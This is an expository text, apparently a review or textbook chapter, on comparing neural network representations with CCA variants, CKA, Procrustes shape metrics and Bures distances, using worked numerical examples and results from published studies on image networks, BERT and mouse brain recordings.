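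PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA is close to linear regression. Squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the score into the share of X's variance that the best linear prediction from Y explains. This share is 0.8 for the layer that shares u and 0.2 for the layer that shares v. Both PWCCA and regression give X and [u, 2v] a score of 1, because the canonical correlations between them are all 1 and weighting them differently doesn't change their average.

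Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the generalising networks were more alike, while the memorising networks were as different from each other as they were from the generalising ones. In another experiment, 200 networks with different starting weights and learning rates fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, although many of them reached similar test accuracy. Earlier work that deleted filters and measured the damage had found almost the same clusters, which is some evidence that PWCCA detects real differences.

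### The theorem on wide layers

The score between X and [2u, w] is hard to interpret for another reason. Centred patterns over four photographs form a three-dimensional space. Two independent neurons span a plane in this space, and any two planes through the origin share at least a line. Any two such layers therefore have at least one canonical correlation of 1, whatever the networks compute, and the mean of their two correlations cannot fall below 0.5. If each layer has a third independent neuron, both layers span the whole space and every canonical correlation is 1, which is the counting problem described earlier.

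Kornblith and colleagues proved that this problem extends to every measure whose value doesn't change when we multiply its first argument by an invertible matrix. Let X and Y be matrices with n rows, one per probe input, and p columns. Suppose both have rank n, meaning that their rows are linearly independent, which requires p to be at least n. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every such measure s and every representation Z.

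The proof constructs an invertible matrix A such that XA = Y. The n rows of X are independent vectors in a p-dimensional space. We add p − n rows to complete them to a basis of that space, and call the resulting square matrix X′. We construct Y′ from Y in the same way. Both matrices are invertible, so A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible too. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. Since the measure is invariant to invertible linear transformations, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). For centred layers, n − 1 independent neurons are enough, because the other rows determine the last one.

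The proof does not involve correlations, so averaging them differently cannot help while the invariance remains. The theorem does not always apply to SVCCA, which is invariant only to transformations that don't change which directions pass the cut-off. PWCCA lacks this invariance because its weights depend on the strength of each direction. But when two layers both span the whole space, all their canonical correlations are 1, so their weighted average is also 1. To avoid the problem altogether, a measure has to use the strengths of the directions, which the first step of CCA discards.

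### From a test of independence to CKA

CKA begins with a kernel, a function that takes two inputs' activation vectors and returns their similarity as a number. Applying it to every pair of probe inputs gives a table for each network, K for the first and L for the second. The simplest kernel is the linear kernel, or inner product, and its table is called the Gram matrix.

Gretton and colleagues introduced the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. Its usual estimate is

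HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H is the matrix that centres a table and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For the linear kernel, the trace multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. By the earlier identity between Gram matrices and pairs of neurons, dividing this total by (n − 1)² gives the sum of all the squared covariances between the two layers' neurons. It is zero only if no neuron in either layer has a linear relation with any neuron in the other. Some nonlinear kernels make it sensitive to every kind of dependence.

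HSIC has no fixed scale. Doubling all the activations in one network multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by what each table gives when compared with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. For centred layers and the linear kernel, what remains is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where YᵀX is the table of inner products between the two layers' neurons and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For X = [2u, v] and Y = [u, 2v], the inner products between neurons are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the top is 4 + 4 = 8. Within X they are 4, 0, 0 and 1, which gives √(16 + 1) = √17, and Y gives √17 as well. Linear CKA is therefore 8/17, or about 0.47, where CCA gave 1.

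This result depends on centring. If we add 5 to every activation in both layers and skip the centring, the same formula gives 0.995. The large constant dominates every inner product, so the two tables look nearly alike whatever else the layers contain.

Little of this was new in 2019. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, trace the uncentred version to work on kernels by Cristianini and colleagues in 2001, and the centred version to Cortes and colleagues in 2012. With a linear kernel, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976. Kornblith and colleagues added the case for using CKA on neural networks.

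### How the weighting differs from CCA

Part of that case is a formula that shows exactly how CKA and CCA are related. We can describe a centred layer X by its principal directions, which are perpendicular patterns a₁, a₂ and so on, each of length 1. Each aᵢ has a strength λᵢ, the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance along it. The Gram matrix of X is then the sum of the terms λᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ. Let Y have patterns bⱼ with strengths μⱼ. Multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

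Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩²

where ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩ is the inner product of the two patterns. Dividing by √(Σλᵢ²) and √(Σμⱼ²), the sizes of the two Gram matrices, gives linear CKA. The mean squared canonical correlation is the same double sum with every λ and μ set to 1, divided by the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write the two formulas side by side in this way. CKA is therefore CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the product of their variances.

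In the worked example, the strengths along u and v are 4 and 1 in X, and 1 and 4 in Y. The patterns agree perfectly, so the weighted sum is 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8. With these strengths, the sum could reach at most 17, if X and Y had the same strong direction. The table compares X = [2u, v] with each of the three layers introduced so far.

| Compared with X | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Variance of X explained by regression | Linear CKA |
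|---|---|---|---|---|
| [u, 2v]: same patterns, strengths exchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| [2u, w]: only the strong pattern shared | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| [2w, v]: only the weak pattern shared | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA and linear CKA are two ends of a continuum. They add a penalty to CCA that reduces the influence of weak directions. A penalty of zero gives ordinary CCA, and the result approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows. For X and [u, 2v], a penalty of 1 gives a score of 0.90, compared with 1 for CCA and 0.47 for linear CKA. They advise against using these intermediate versions to explore networks, because one would have to choose the penalty and the score would be harder to interpret.

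Kornblith and colleagues offer evidence that the directions of highest variance in a layer, whether or not they matter most, are consistent between networks. When they plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the top two directions of a layer, the plots looked similar for networks trained from different seeds. They also applied one network's Gram matrix to the principal directions of another's, and found that the two matrices acted alike only on the directions with the highest variance. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in the dataset.

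But the weights fall off steeply as variance decreases. A direction with a tenth of the top direction's variance in both networks gets a hundredth of the top direction's weight. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal directions of the last layer of BERT, a language model, weakest first, and compared the reduced layer with the original. The CKA distance (one minus CKA) didn't exceed the usual distance between differently seeded networks until they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear sentiment classifier using the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The PWCCA distance exceeded its own usual value between seeds after they had deleted about 55% of the directions, when accuracy was still 75%.

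Csiszárik and colleagues raise a related objection. They connected the lower part of one network to the upper part of another through a linear layer that could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The combined network performed better when they trained this layer on the task than when they chose it to reproduce as much of the activations' variance as possible. The directions with the most variance were therefore not the most useful for the task. This counts against both SVCCA and CKA, which rank directions by variance, but it doesn't justify giving every direction equal weight.

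### Kernels that emphasise close neighbours

The linear kernel gives large distances between inputs a lot of influence, while the radial basis function (RBF) kernel lets one choose how much small distances count. The RBF kernel computes the similarity of two inputs as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activation vectors and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the score.

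The median distance is 2 in both X and [u, 2v]. A bandwidth of 0.8 times the median gives a CKA of 0.49, close to the linear result. With 0.4 the score rises to 0.73, and with 0.2 it's 0.997. At the narrowest bandwidth, each photograph in both layers is similar to almost nothing except itself, so the tables match even though the cat's nearest neighbour is different. With thousands of probe inputs, many will have closer neighbours and the effect will be weaker. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default.

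### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test in 2019 for choosing between the measures. The test compares two networks with the same architecture but different seeds. For each layer in the first network, the layer in the second with the highest similarity score should be the one in the same position.

Kornblith and colleagues ran this test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had ten layers, and their average accuracy was 89.4%. They left the output layer out of the test. They also tested the encoders of ten Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had twelve sublayers, and they recorded activations at four points within each one, so the last column of the table gives the range over those points.

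| Measure | Layers correctly matched, convolutional networks | Sublayers correctly matched, Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
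| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% | 80.8–95.8% |

In the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right. Most of the CCA variants did no better than chance, which is about 11% with nine layers to choose from. Changing the cut-off for SVCCA didn't help. The gap between linear HSIC and linear CKA comes entirely from the normalisation, probably because unnormalised HSIC favours the layers with the largest activations.

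On Transformers, by contrast, all the measures did far better than chance, and mean squared CCA and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Layer width probably explains the difference. The Transformer's sublayers all have the same number of neurons, but in the convolutional networks the first layer outputs 16 channels at 32 by 32 positions, or 16,384 values per image, while the last hidden layer has 64. Over the 50,000 training images, a layer of 64 neurons would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 with 16,384 unrelated neurons, but only 0.001 with 64 unrelated ones. If this advantage made every layer look most similar to the same wide layer near the input, one match in nine would be correct, which is roughly what CCA and PWCCA achieved. The 99% against 11% result is therefore good evidence against using CCA on layers of very unequal width, but weaker evidence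 that CKA is better in general.

Even in the Transformers, though, CCA missed the effect of an operation that rescales each neuron separately, directly before one of the four points. CCA is invariant to this rescaling, so it gives exactly the same scores before and after. With linear CKA, the share of correct matches rose from 78.6% before the rescaling to 95.6% after it. After the rescaling, CKA also showed a regular alternation between the encoder's two kinds of sublayer, which recurred across seeds.

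### What CKA showed about width, depth and architecture

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to study how a network's design affects its representations. These experiments, also from 2019, used small image networks.

The first finding was that networks trained from different seeds became more alike as the number of channels per layer increased, with their CKA approaching 1. Early layers reached this level with fewer channels than later ones. Morcos and colleagues had already found the same effect of width using PWCCA, on networks from a quarter of the standard width to seven times it. The two measures weight directions very differently, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. Morcos and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.96 between the PWCCA distance within a group of networks and their test accuracy, and suggested that the distance might predict accuracy without a separate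 set of test images. However, the groups differed in width, which could have raised both similarity and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't establish that the two are related apart from width.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study networks that were too deep. They started from a ten-layer network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Average accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% when they doubled the depth, but fell to 93.7% with four repetitions and 91.3% with eight. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, suggesting that the later layers contributed little. To check this, they trained a linear classifier on each layer. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supports this interpretation. They did not find the same problem in residual networks, whose shortcut connections add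 a block's input to its output. The CKA scores for these networks formed a grid, because activations taken after the additions resembled each other more than they resembled activations inside the blocks.

CKA could also match layers between different architectures. When Kornblith and colleagues compared shallow networks with deeper ones, with or without shortcut connections, the deeper networks' additional layers seemed to fit in between those of the shallower networks. The other measures showed no meaningful correspondence between architectures. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones, and both differed much more from untrained networks. The comparison with untrained networks helps rule out the possibility that the trained networks look alike only because they have the same architecture.

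### Is matching layers a fair test?

The layer-matching test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most alike. This is reasonable for networks with the same design, data and accuracy, where each layer's output has to be useful to the next. Ding and colleagues found some independent support for this in BERT, where the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on a layer depended strongly on the layer's depth and only weakly on the random seed. A measure that is more sensitive to the seed than to depth is therefore responding to differences that have little effect on what the layer can be used for.

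This assumption can fail. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) point out that the test's validity depends on the grouping of layers it assumes. For example, if half the layers in the network with eight times the usual depth are nearly the same, a good measure could match a layer to one in a different position, and that error wouldn't be evidence against the measure. Two networks might also reach the same intermediate result one layer apart. The benchmark includes a different test that compares layers within a single network, where similarity should fall as layers get further apart. This test doesn't assume that separately trained networks perform the same steps at the same layers, but it still assumes that representations change steadily with depth.

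Whether a metric passes also depends on what the test compares. Kornblith and colleagues asked only which layer of the second network was closest. Ding and colleagues compared the distance between corresponding layers of two BERT models with the distances between layers inside one model. PWCCA failed this stricter test because it placed the seventh layers of two models further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers four and ten of the same model. The two studies used different Transformers, so they don't isolate the effect of the test. But PWCCA could in principle pass Kornblith's test and fail Ding's, because Kornblith's requires only that the other candidate layers be even further away than the matching one.

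Similarity scores might also reflect a network's architecture rather than what it has learned. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three tasks from neuroscience. All the networks learned their tasks well, yet SVCCA grouped them by architecture and type of nonlinearity, and CKA gave similar groupings. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network of the same type were more alike than two trained networks of different types. On this evidence, replacing CCA with CKA doesn't remove the influence of architecture.

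The test also uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means that two layers are nearly the same. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear layer into a trained network and adjusted it to lower the CKA between its input and output while preserving the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. Residual networks trained from different seeds averaged a CKA of 0.92 when a trained linear layer connected them. A network can thus score lower against a linearly altered version of itself than against a different network.

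By then, CKA had become the usual choice. Csiszárik and colleagues called it the state of the art and concentrated on it because of the 2019 layer-matching results. It's also practical because it's symmetric, has no cut-off and requires no matrix decomposition, although [its estimates can be biased when there are few probe inputs]. The theorem on wide layers is a stronger argument than the layer-matching test, because it holds for every architecture and doesn't depend on which layers ought to match. But the theorem only rules out invariance to all invertible linear transformations. It doesn't justify weighting directions by the product of their variances, and Kornblith and colleagues left open whether another weighting would work better.

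## What do shape metrics measure, and what is gained by a true distance?

Statistical shape analysis compares objects such as bones by marking corresponding points on them, called landmarks. In 1977 David Kendall defined an object's shape as what remains of its landmarks after ignoring their position, orientation and overall size. Williams and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks, using the probe inputs as landmarks. Each layer maps the inputs to points in its activation space, and two layers have the same shape if some allowed transformation carries one set of points exactly onto the other. Otherwise, the distance between the layers is the difference that remains after the best alignment. Kendall didn't ignore reflections, but researchers comparing networks usually ignore them because exchanging two neurons is a reflection.

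The method starts with a feature map, a preparation step such as centring that also gives both layers the same number of columns. For prepared layers X and Y, Williams and colleagues' first proposition concerns the distance

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖

where the minimum runs over all transformations T in the allowed set G, and the bars have the same meaning as in the formula for CKA. Their second proposition concerns the angle

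θ(X, Y) = min arccos⟨X, YT⟩

This version first rescales both layers so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, which removes differences in overall size. The brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. Because both matrices have norm 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, and the arccosine gives the angle.

By both propositions, the result is a metric if G is a group of transformations that preserve distances. A metric is zero only between equivalent layers and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y.

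### Why the alignments must form a group

A group of transformations includes the one that changes nothing, the inverse of every member and the combination of any two members. Without inverses, d(X, Y) and d(Y, X) can differ. Suppose the only options are to leave a layer alone or to turn it clockwise by 90 degrees. If a clockwise turn carries Y onto X, then d(X, Y) is zero. But carrying X onto Y takes an anticlockwise turn, which isn't allowed, so d(Y, X) is usually positive.

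The triangle inequality can fail when two allowed transformations combine into one that isn't allowed. Suppose we allow rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction. A layer is then at distance zero from a copy rotated by 10 degrees, and that copy is at distance zero from a second copy rotated by 20 degrees. But the distance between the original and the second copy is positive, so it is greater than the sum of the other two distances, which is zero.

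Allowing every invertible linear transformation satisfies the group condition but violates the other condition, because stretching changes distances. Alignment then amounts to linear regression. Let u, v and w be the perpendicular patterns of length 1 from the example with four photographs. Predicting the layer [u, 2v] from [2u, w] leaves a remainder of 2v, which has length 2. Predicting [2u, w] from [u, 2v] leaves w, which has length 1. The remainder depends on which layer is predicted, so it is not a true distance.

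The triangle inequality follows from these two conditions. Let R be the best alignment of Y onto Z, and S the best alignment of Z onto X. Doing R and then S is an allowed way to align Y with X, because G contains every combination of its members, though there may be a better one. So d(X, Y) is at most ‖X − YRS‖. By the ordinary triangle inequality, this is at most ‖X − ZS‖ + ‖ZS − YRS‖. The first term is d(X, Z). In the second term, S acts on both matrices and preserves distances, so we can remove it, which leaves ‖Z − YR‖ = d(Z, Y).

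Orthogonal transformations are the only linear transformations of activation space that preserve all distances. G can therefore be the group of all rotations and reflections, or any smaller group within it, such as the permutations.

### Solving the Procrustes problem

Procrustes distance is the Euclidean version with centring as the feature map and every orthogonal transformation in G. There are infinitely many rotations to try, but a formula that Peter Schönemann published in 1966 gives the best one directly. The squared distance after applying an orthogonal matrix Q is

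‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2⟨X, YQ⟩

The first two terms don't depend on Q, so the task is to make the overlap ⟨X, YQ⟩ as large as possible:

1. Compute XᵀY, the table of inner products between the neurons of X and the neurons of Y.
2. Write this table as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are orthogonal, and S has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
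3. Set Q = VUᵀ.

To see why this works, let Z = VᵀQU. The overlap is then σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the overlap is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1. Z is then the identity matrix, which gives Q = VUᵀ. The largest overlap is the sum of the singular values, so

d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

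Let X = [2u, v] and Y = [−2v, u], which is the stretched layer [u, 2v] after a quarter turn. Compared entry by entry, they are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. The matrix XᵀY has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and its singular values are 2 and 2, which sum to 4. Each layer has a squared size of 5, so the squared Procrustes distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2, and the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. The best alignment undoes the quarter turn, so the remaining distance is due to the stretch.

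A lemma in the paper's *Supplementary Information* gives the solution as UVᵀ, but the proof below it correctly derives VUᵀ. In this example, code that used the wrong order would turn Y a further 90 degrees in the wrong direction, giving a distance of 4.24, the largest that any rotation or reflection could produce.

### From strict matching to linear invariance

If G contains only permutations, the distance depends on the best one-to-one pairing of neurons. Finding this pairing is a standard assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, whereas trying every ordering would be infeasible for all but very small layers. The Procrustes solution for rotations also takes cubic time.

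Most invertible linear transformations change distances, so they can't belong to G. Williams and colleagues instead use the feature map to make the comparison invariant to them. They whiten each layer, as the first step of CCA does, rescaling its perpendicular directions of variation to equal variance, and then find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two layers. If an invertible linear transformation relates the original layers, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the alignment removes this difference. The resulting angle is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, so CCA is a special case of Procrustes alignment.

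Partial whitening covers the settings in between. For a centred layer X, the feature map is

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

where I is the identity matrix and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the layer stays as it is, and at α = 0 the map whitens it completely. For X = [2u, v] the formula gives [(1 + α)u, v], so α controls how much of the difference in strength survives. The table shows the resulting angles between X and the three layers that the comparison of CCA and CKA used.

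| Compared with X = [2u, v] | α = 1 (Procrustes) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [u, 2v]: same patterns, strengths exchanged | 37° | 23° | 0° |
| [2u, w]: only the strong pattern shared | 37° | 46° | 60° |
| [2w, v]: only the weak pattern shared | 78° | 72° | 60° |

Full whitening has the same weakness as CCA when directions barely vary, and if a direction has no variance, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues therefore say that α usually has to be above zero in practice. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) still uses α = 0, arguing that the extra invariances make distances easier to interpret across layers of different shapes and types. Intermediate values of α also need care because the *Supplementary Information* defines partial whitening by a different formula, which agrees with the one above only at 0 and 1.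 For X and [u, 2v] at α = 0.5, the second formula gives 13 degrees instead of 23.

For convolutional layers, the version that permits shifts uses a group containing every orthogonal mixing of the channels and circular shifts, in which a pattern that leaves one edge of the image re-enters at the opposite edge. Channel mixing and shifts act on different axes of the data, so their combinations still form a distance-preserving group. In the trained networks that Williams and colleagues examined, the best shifts were typically close to zero, so for large collections they dropped the shifts and aligned only the channels. Aligning only the channels also saves a lot of computation. For the earlier layer with 8 by 8 positions and 512 channels, finding the best rotation of all 32,768 columns would take about 64³, or 262,000, times as much computation as finding it for the 512 channels.

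### What goes wrong without the triangle inequality

1 − CKA is not a true distance because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, one layer responding to the four photographs might have a single neuron with the pattern u, a second might have a single neuron with the pattern v, and a third might have both. Their Gram matrices are uuᵀ, vvᵀ and uuᵀ + vvᵀ. The third layer has a linear CKA of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each of the first two, which have a CKA of 0 with each other. If we use 1 − CKA as a distance, the first two layers are 1 apart, but each is only 0.29 from the third, so the route through the third has a length of 0.59. A clustering algorithm that groups each of the first two layers with the third would also group them with each other, even though their CKA is 0.

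1 − CKA equals half the squared distance between the two Gram matrices after each has been scaled to size 1, and squared distances do not generally satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, three villages spaced one kilometre apart along a straight road have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes this. Since CKA is a cosine, its arccosine is an angle, and angles obey the triangle inequality. The three angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, so the two smaller ones add up to exactly the largest.

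Taking the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is more similar, so it can't affect the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues used, or which networks are nearest to a given one. It matters for methods that add distances or depend on their exact sizes, such as some clustering methods and methods that place networks on a map. Fast search algorithms also rely on the triangle inequality to rule out distant candidates without computing the distance to each one, and several guarantees about clustering and nearest-neighbour prediction assume a metric.

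Williams and colleagues checked how often real data violate the triangle inequality. They measured dissimilarity as one minus the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, much as earlier researchers had subtracted the mean canonical correlation from one. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were farther apart directly than by a path through some third region. Representational similarity analysis with rank correlations produced 14 such pairs. In the first layer of a collection of image networks, the Procrustes-based measure produced violations for 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs. They had expected more violations in large collections of similar networks, because the arccosine curves most strongly when similarity is near 1.

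The choice also changed how the brain regions clustered. The trees produced from the shortcut and from the proper metric were 85.1% similar. The 17 violations probably don't explain all of the difference, because the clustering method, Ward's linkage, uses the sizes of the distances, and the arccosine changes them even where the triangle inequality already holds.

### Brain regions and image networks as points in a space

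The brain data came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings from mice watching visual stimuli. Williams and colleagues used responses to 1,600 frames of a film. They pooled neurons from all recording sessions by region, smoothed the responses over time, averaged them over ten showings and reduced each region to its first 100 principal components. They left out regions with fewer than 100 recorded neurons.

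The image networks came from NAS-Bench-101, a database of 423,624 architectures that share an overall outline but differ in their small building blocks. Williams and colleagues randomly chose 2,000, each trained on CIFAR-10, and compared every pair at five layers by aligning their channels. Including pilot experiments and some unpublished ones, this took the equivalent of 260 years on one processor core.

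Most standard statistical methods need coordinates for each item, which a table of distances doesn't supply. Even if the distances form a proper metric, there may be no set of points in Euclidean space with those distances. Suppose a central network is at distance 1 from three others, which are all at distance 2 from each other. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but in Euclidean space the central network would have to be at the midpoint of each pair of the others, and the three pairs have different midpoints. Researchers therefore need to check on their data whether shape distances can be turned into coordinates.

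Williams and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which looks for coordinates whose distances match a given table as closely as possible. About 20 dimensions gave a good match. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the image networks. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a plot, distorted the distances badly. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend the 20-dimensional coordinates for further analysis, and for their own plots they used the two directions in which those coordinates spread most.

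In the resulting space, cortical regions were separate from subcortical ones, and different layers of the same visual area were close together. Williams and colleagues then used each region's coordinates to predict its score on an anatomical hierarchy that other researchers had derived from the connections between regions. This links what the regions do to how they are connected, but the evidence is suggestive at best because the analysis covers only 29 regions and excludes two others with unusually high or low scores.

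The image networks were arranged similarly at all five layers, so two networks that were close together in the middle of the architecture were likely to be close at the other layers too. The coordinates also predicted the test accuracy of networks that Williams and colleagues had held out from the fit. Even the first layer gave moderately good predictions, which is surprising because that layer has the same design in every network. Any differences there must come from the training signal sent back by the layers above. Williams and colleagues don't report the same prediction from 1 − CKA or another measure that breaks the triangle inequality, so the experiment shows that the distances contain information about accuracy, but not that using a true metric helped.

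### The same distance without any alignment

Procrustes distance looks like a pure alignment method, but one can also compute it by comparing Gram matrices. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, showed that the cosine of its angular version equals the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), a score that other researchers had proposed independently. For centred Gram matrices K and L,

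NBS(K, L) = tr((K^½ L K^½)^½) / √(tr K × tr L)

where tr is again the trace and K^½ is the matrix square root, which gives K when multiplied by itself. Physicists call the top of this fraction the fidelity, and use it to measure how hard two quantum states are to tell apart.

The proof relies on eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves them unchanged. The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Moving the last X to the front gives XXᵀYYᵀ, which is KL. Writing K as K^½K^½ and moving the first K^½ to the end gives K^½LK^½. The fidelity is the sum of the square roots of this matrix's eigenvalues, so it equals the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which is the overlap after the best rotation. The denominator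 is ‖X‖ × ‖Y‖, because the diagonal of a Gram matrix contains the squared length of each input's activation vector.

For X = [2u, v] and Y = [u, 2v], K is 4uuᵀ + vvᵀ and L is uuᵀ + 4vvᵀ. The matrix K^½LK^½ is 4uuᵀ + 4vvᵀ, and its square root has trace 4. K and L both have trace 5, so NBS is 4/5, the cosine of the 37-degree angle in the table above. The same argument shows that the ordinary Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, an established metric between matrices such as K and L.

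This equality removes the requirement for layers of equal width. If X has 100 neurons and Y has 300, XᵀY is a 100 × 300 matrix, which still has singular values, so the formulas still work. The result is the same as if the narrower layer were padded with columns of zeros. Since the Bures distance is a metric on Gram matrices, which have the same size whatever the width, the triangle inequality also holds for collections of networks with different widths. The other common solution, reducing the wider layer to its main directions, discards information and is unnecessary here.

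Harvey and colleagues also used the equality to show that the distance, suitably scaled, converges as the number of probe inputs or neurons grows. The alignment formula shows this for inputs, because the covariances between neurons converge, and the Bures formula shows it for neurons, because the Gram matrices converge. These results do not determine how many inputs a reliable estimate needs.

NBS resembles CKA, since both compare Gram matrices and divide by their sizes, but CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of XᵀY where NBS adds up the values themselves. For X and Y in the example, CKA is 0.47 and NBS is 0.8. In Harvey and colleagues' simulations with random matrices, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three. They also derived limits on the gap:

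CKA / √(r × s) ≤ NBS² ≤ CKA × (the smaller of r and s)

where r and s are the numbers of independent directions in the two layers. These limits say little about wide layers. If both layers have 100 independent directions and their CKA is 0.5, the inequality permits any NBS from 0.07 up to 1.

The two scores also correspond to different paths between Gram matrices. CKA corresponds to straight lines, and extending a line from one Gram matrix beyond another can lead to a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no set of activations can produce. This can matter when researchers train a network to increase its CKA with a target. The shortest paths of the Bures distance avoid the problem. Harvey and colleagues don't conclude that the Bures distance is better in general, and recommend deciding case by case.

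### Networks with noisy responses

The metrics so far assume that a network always gives the same response to the same input. But responses in the brain vary, and the variance of a neuron's response to a repeated stimulus is often larger than its mean. Some artificial networks are also random by design. Averaging over repetitions hides differences that may matter, because how well two inputs can be distinguished from a network's responses depends on how much the two sets of responses overlap, as well as on the distance between their means.

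In *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) extended shape metrics to stochastic networks, which respond to each input with a probability distribution over activations instead of a single point. To compare two networks, they measure the distance between the networks' distributions for each input, take the square root of the average squared distance, and look for the rotation that makes the result smallest. The proof that this gives a metric follows the earlier pattern, provided that the distance between distributions is itself a metric and the allowed transformations preserve it.

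Many familiar ways of comparing distributions are unsuitable here because they stop reflecting how far apart the responses are as the noise disappears. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, goes to infinity for any two different points. Duong and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to make one distribution match the other. For Gaussian distributions, its square is the sum of the squared distance between the means and the squared Bures distance between the covariance matrices, which describe the size and direction of the noise. Changing the weights of these two terms makes it possible to compare only the average responses, only the noise, or both.

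The first test of the method used 99 artificial networks, each with two neurons and five inputs. All the networks had the same average responses up to rotation, but the size and correlation of their noise varied over an 11-by-9 grid of settings. CKA, CCA and representational similarity analysis could not recover the grid because they compare only averages. A metric on the noise alone also failed, because a 90-degree rotation makes positively correlated noise look like negatively correlated noise. Only the combined metric recovered the grid, because it requires the same rotation to align both the averages and the noise.

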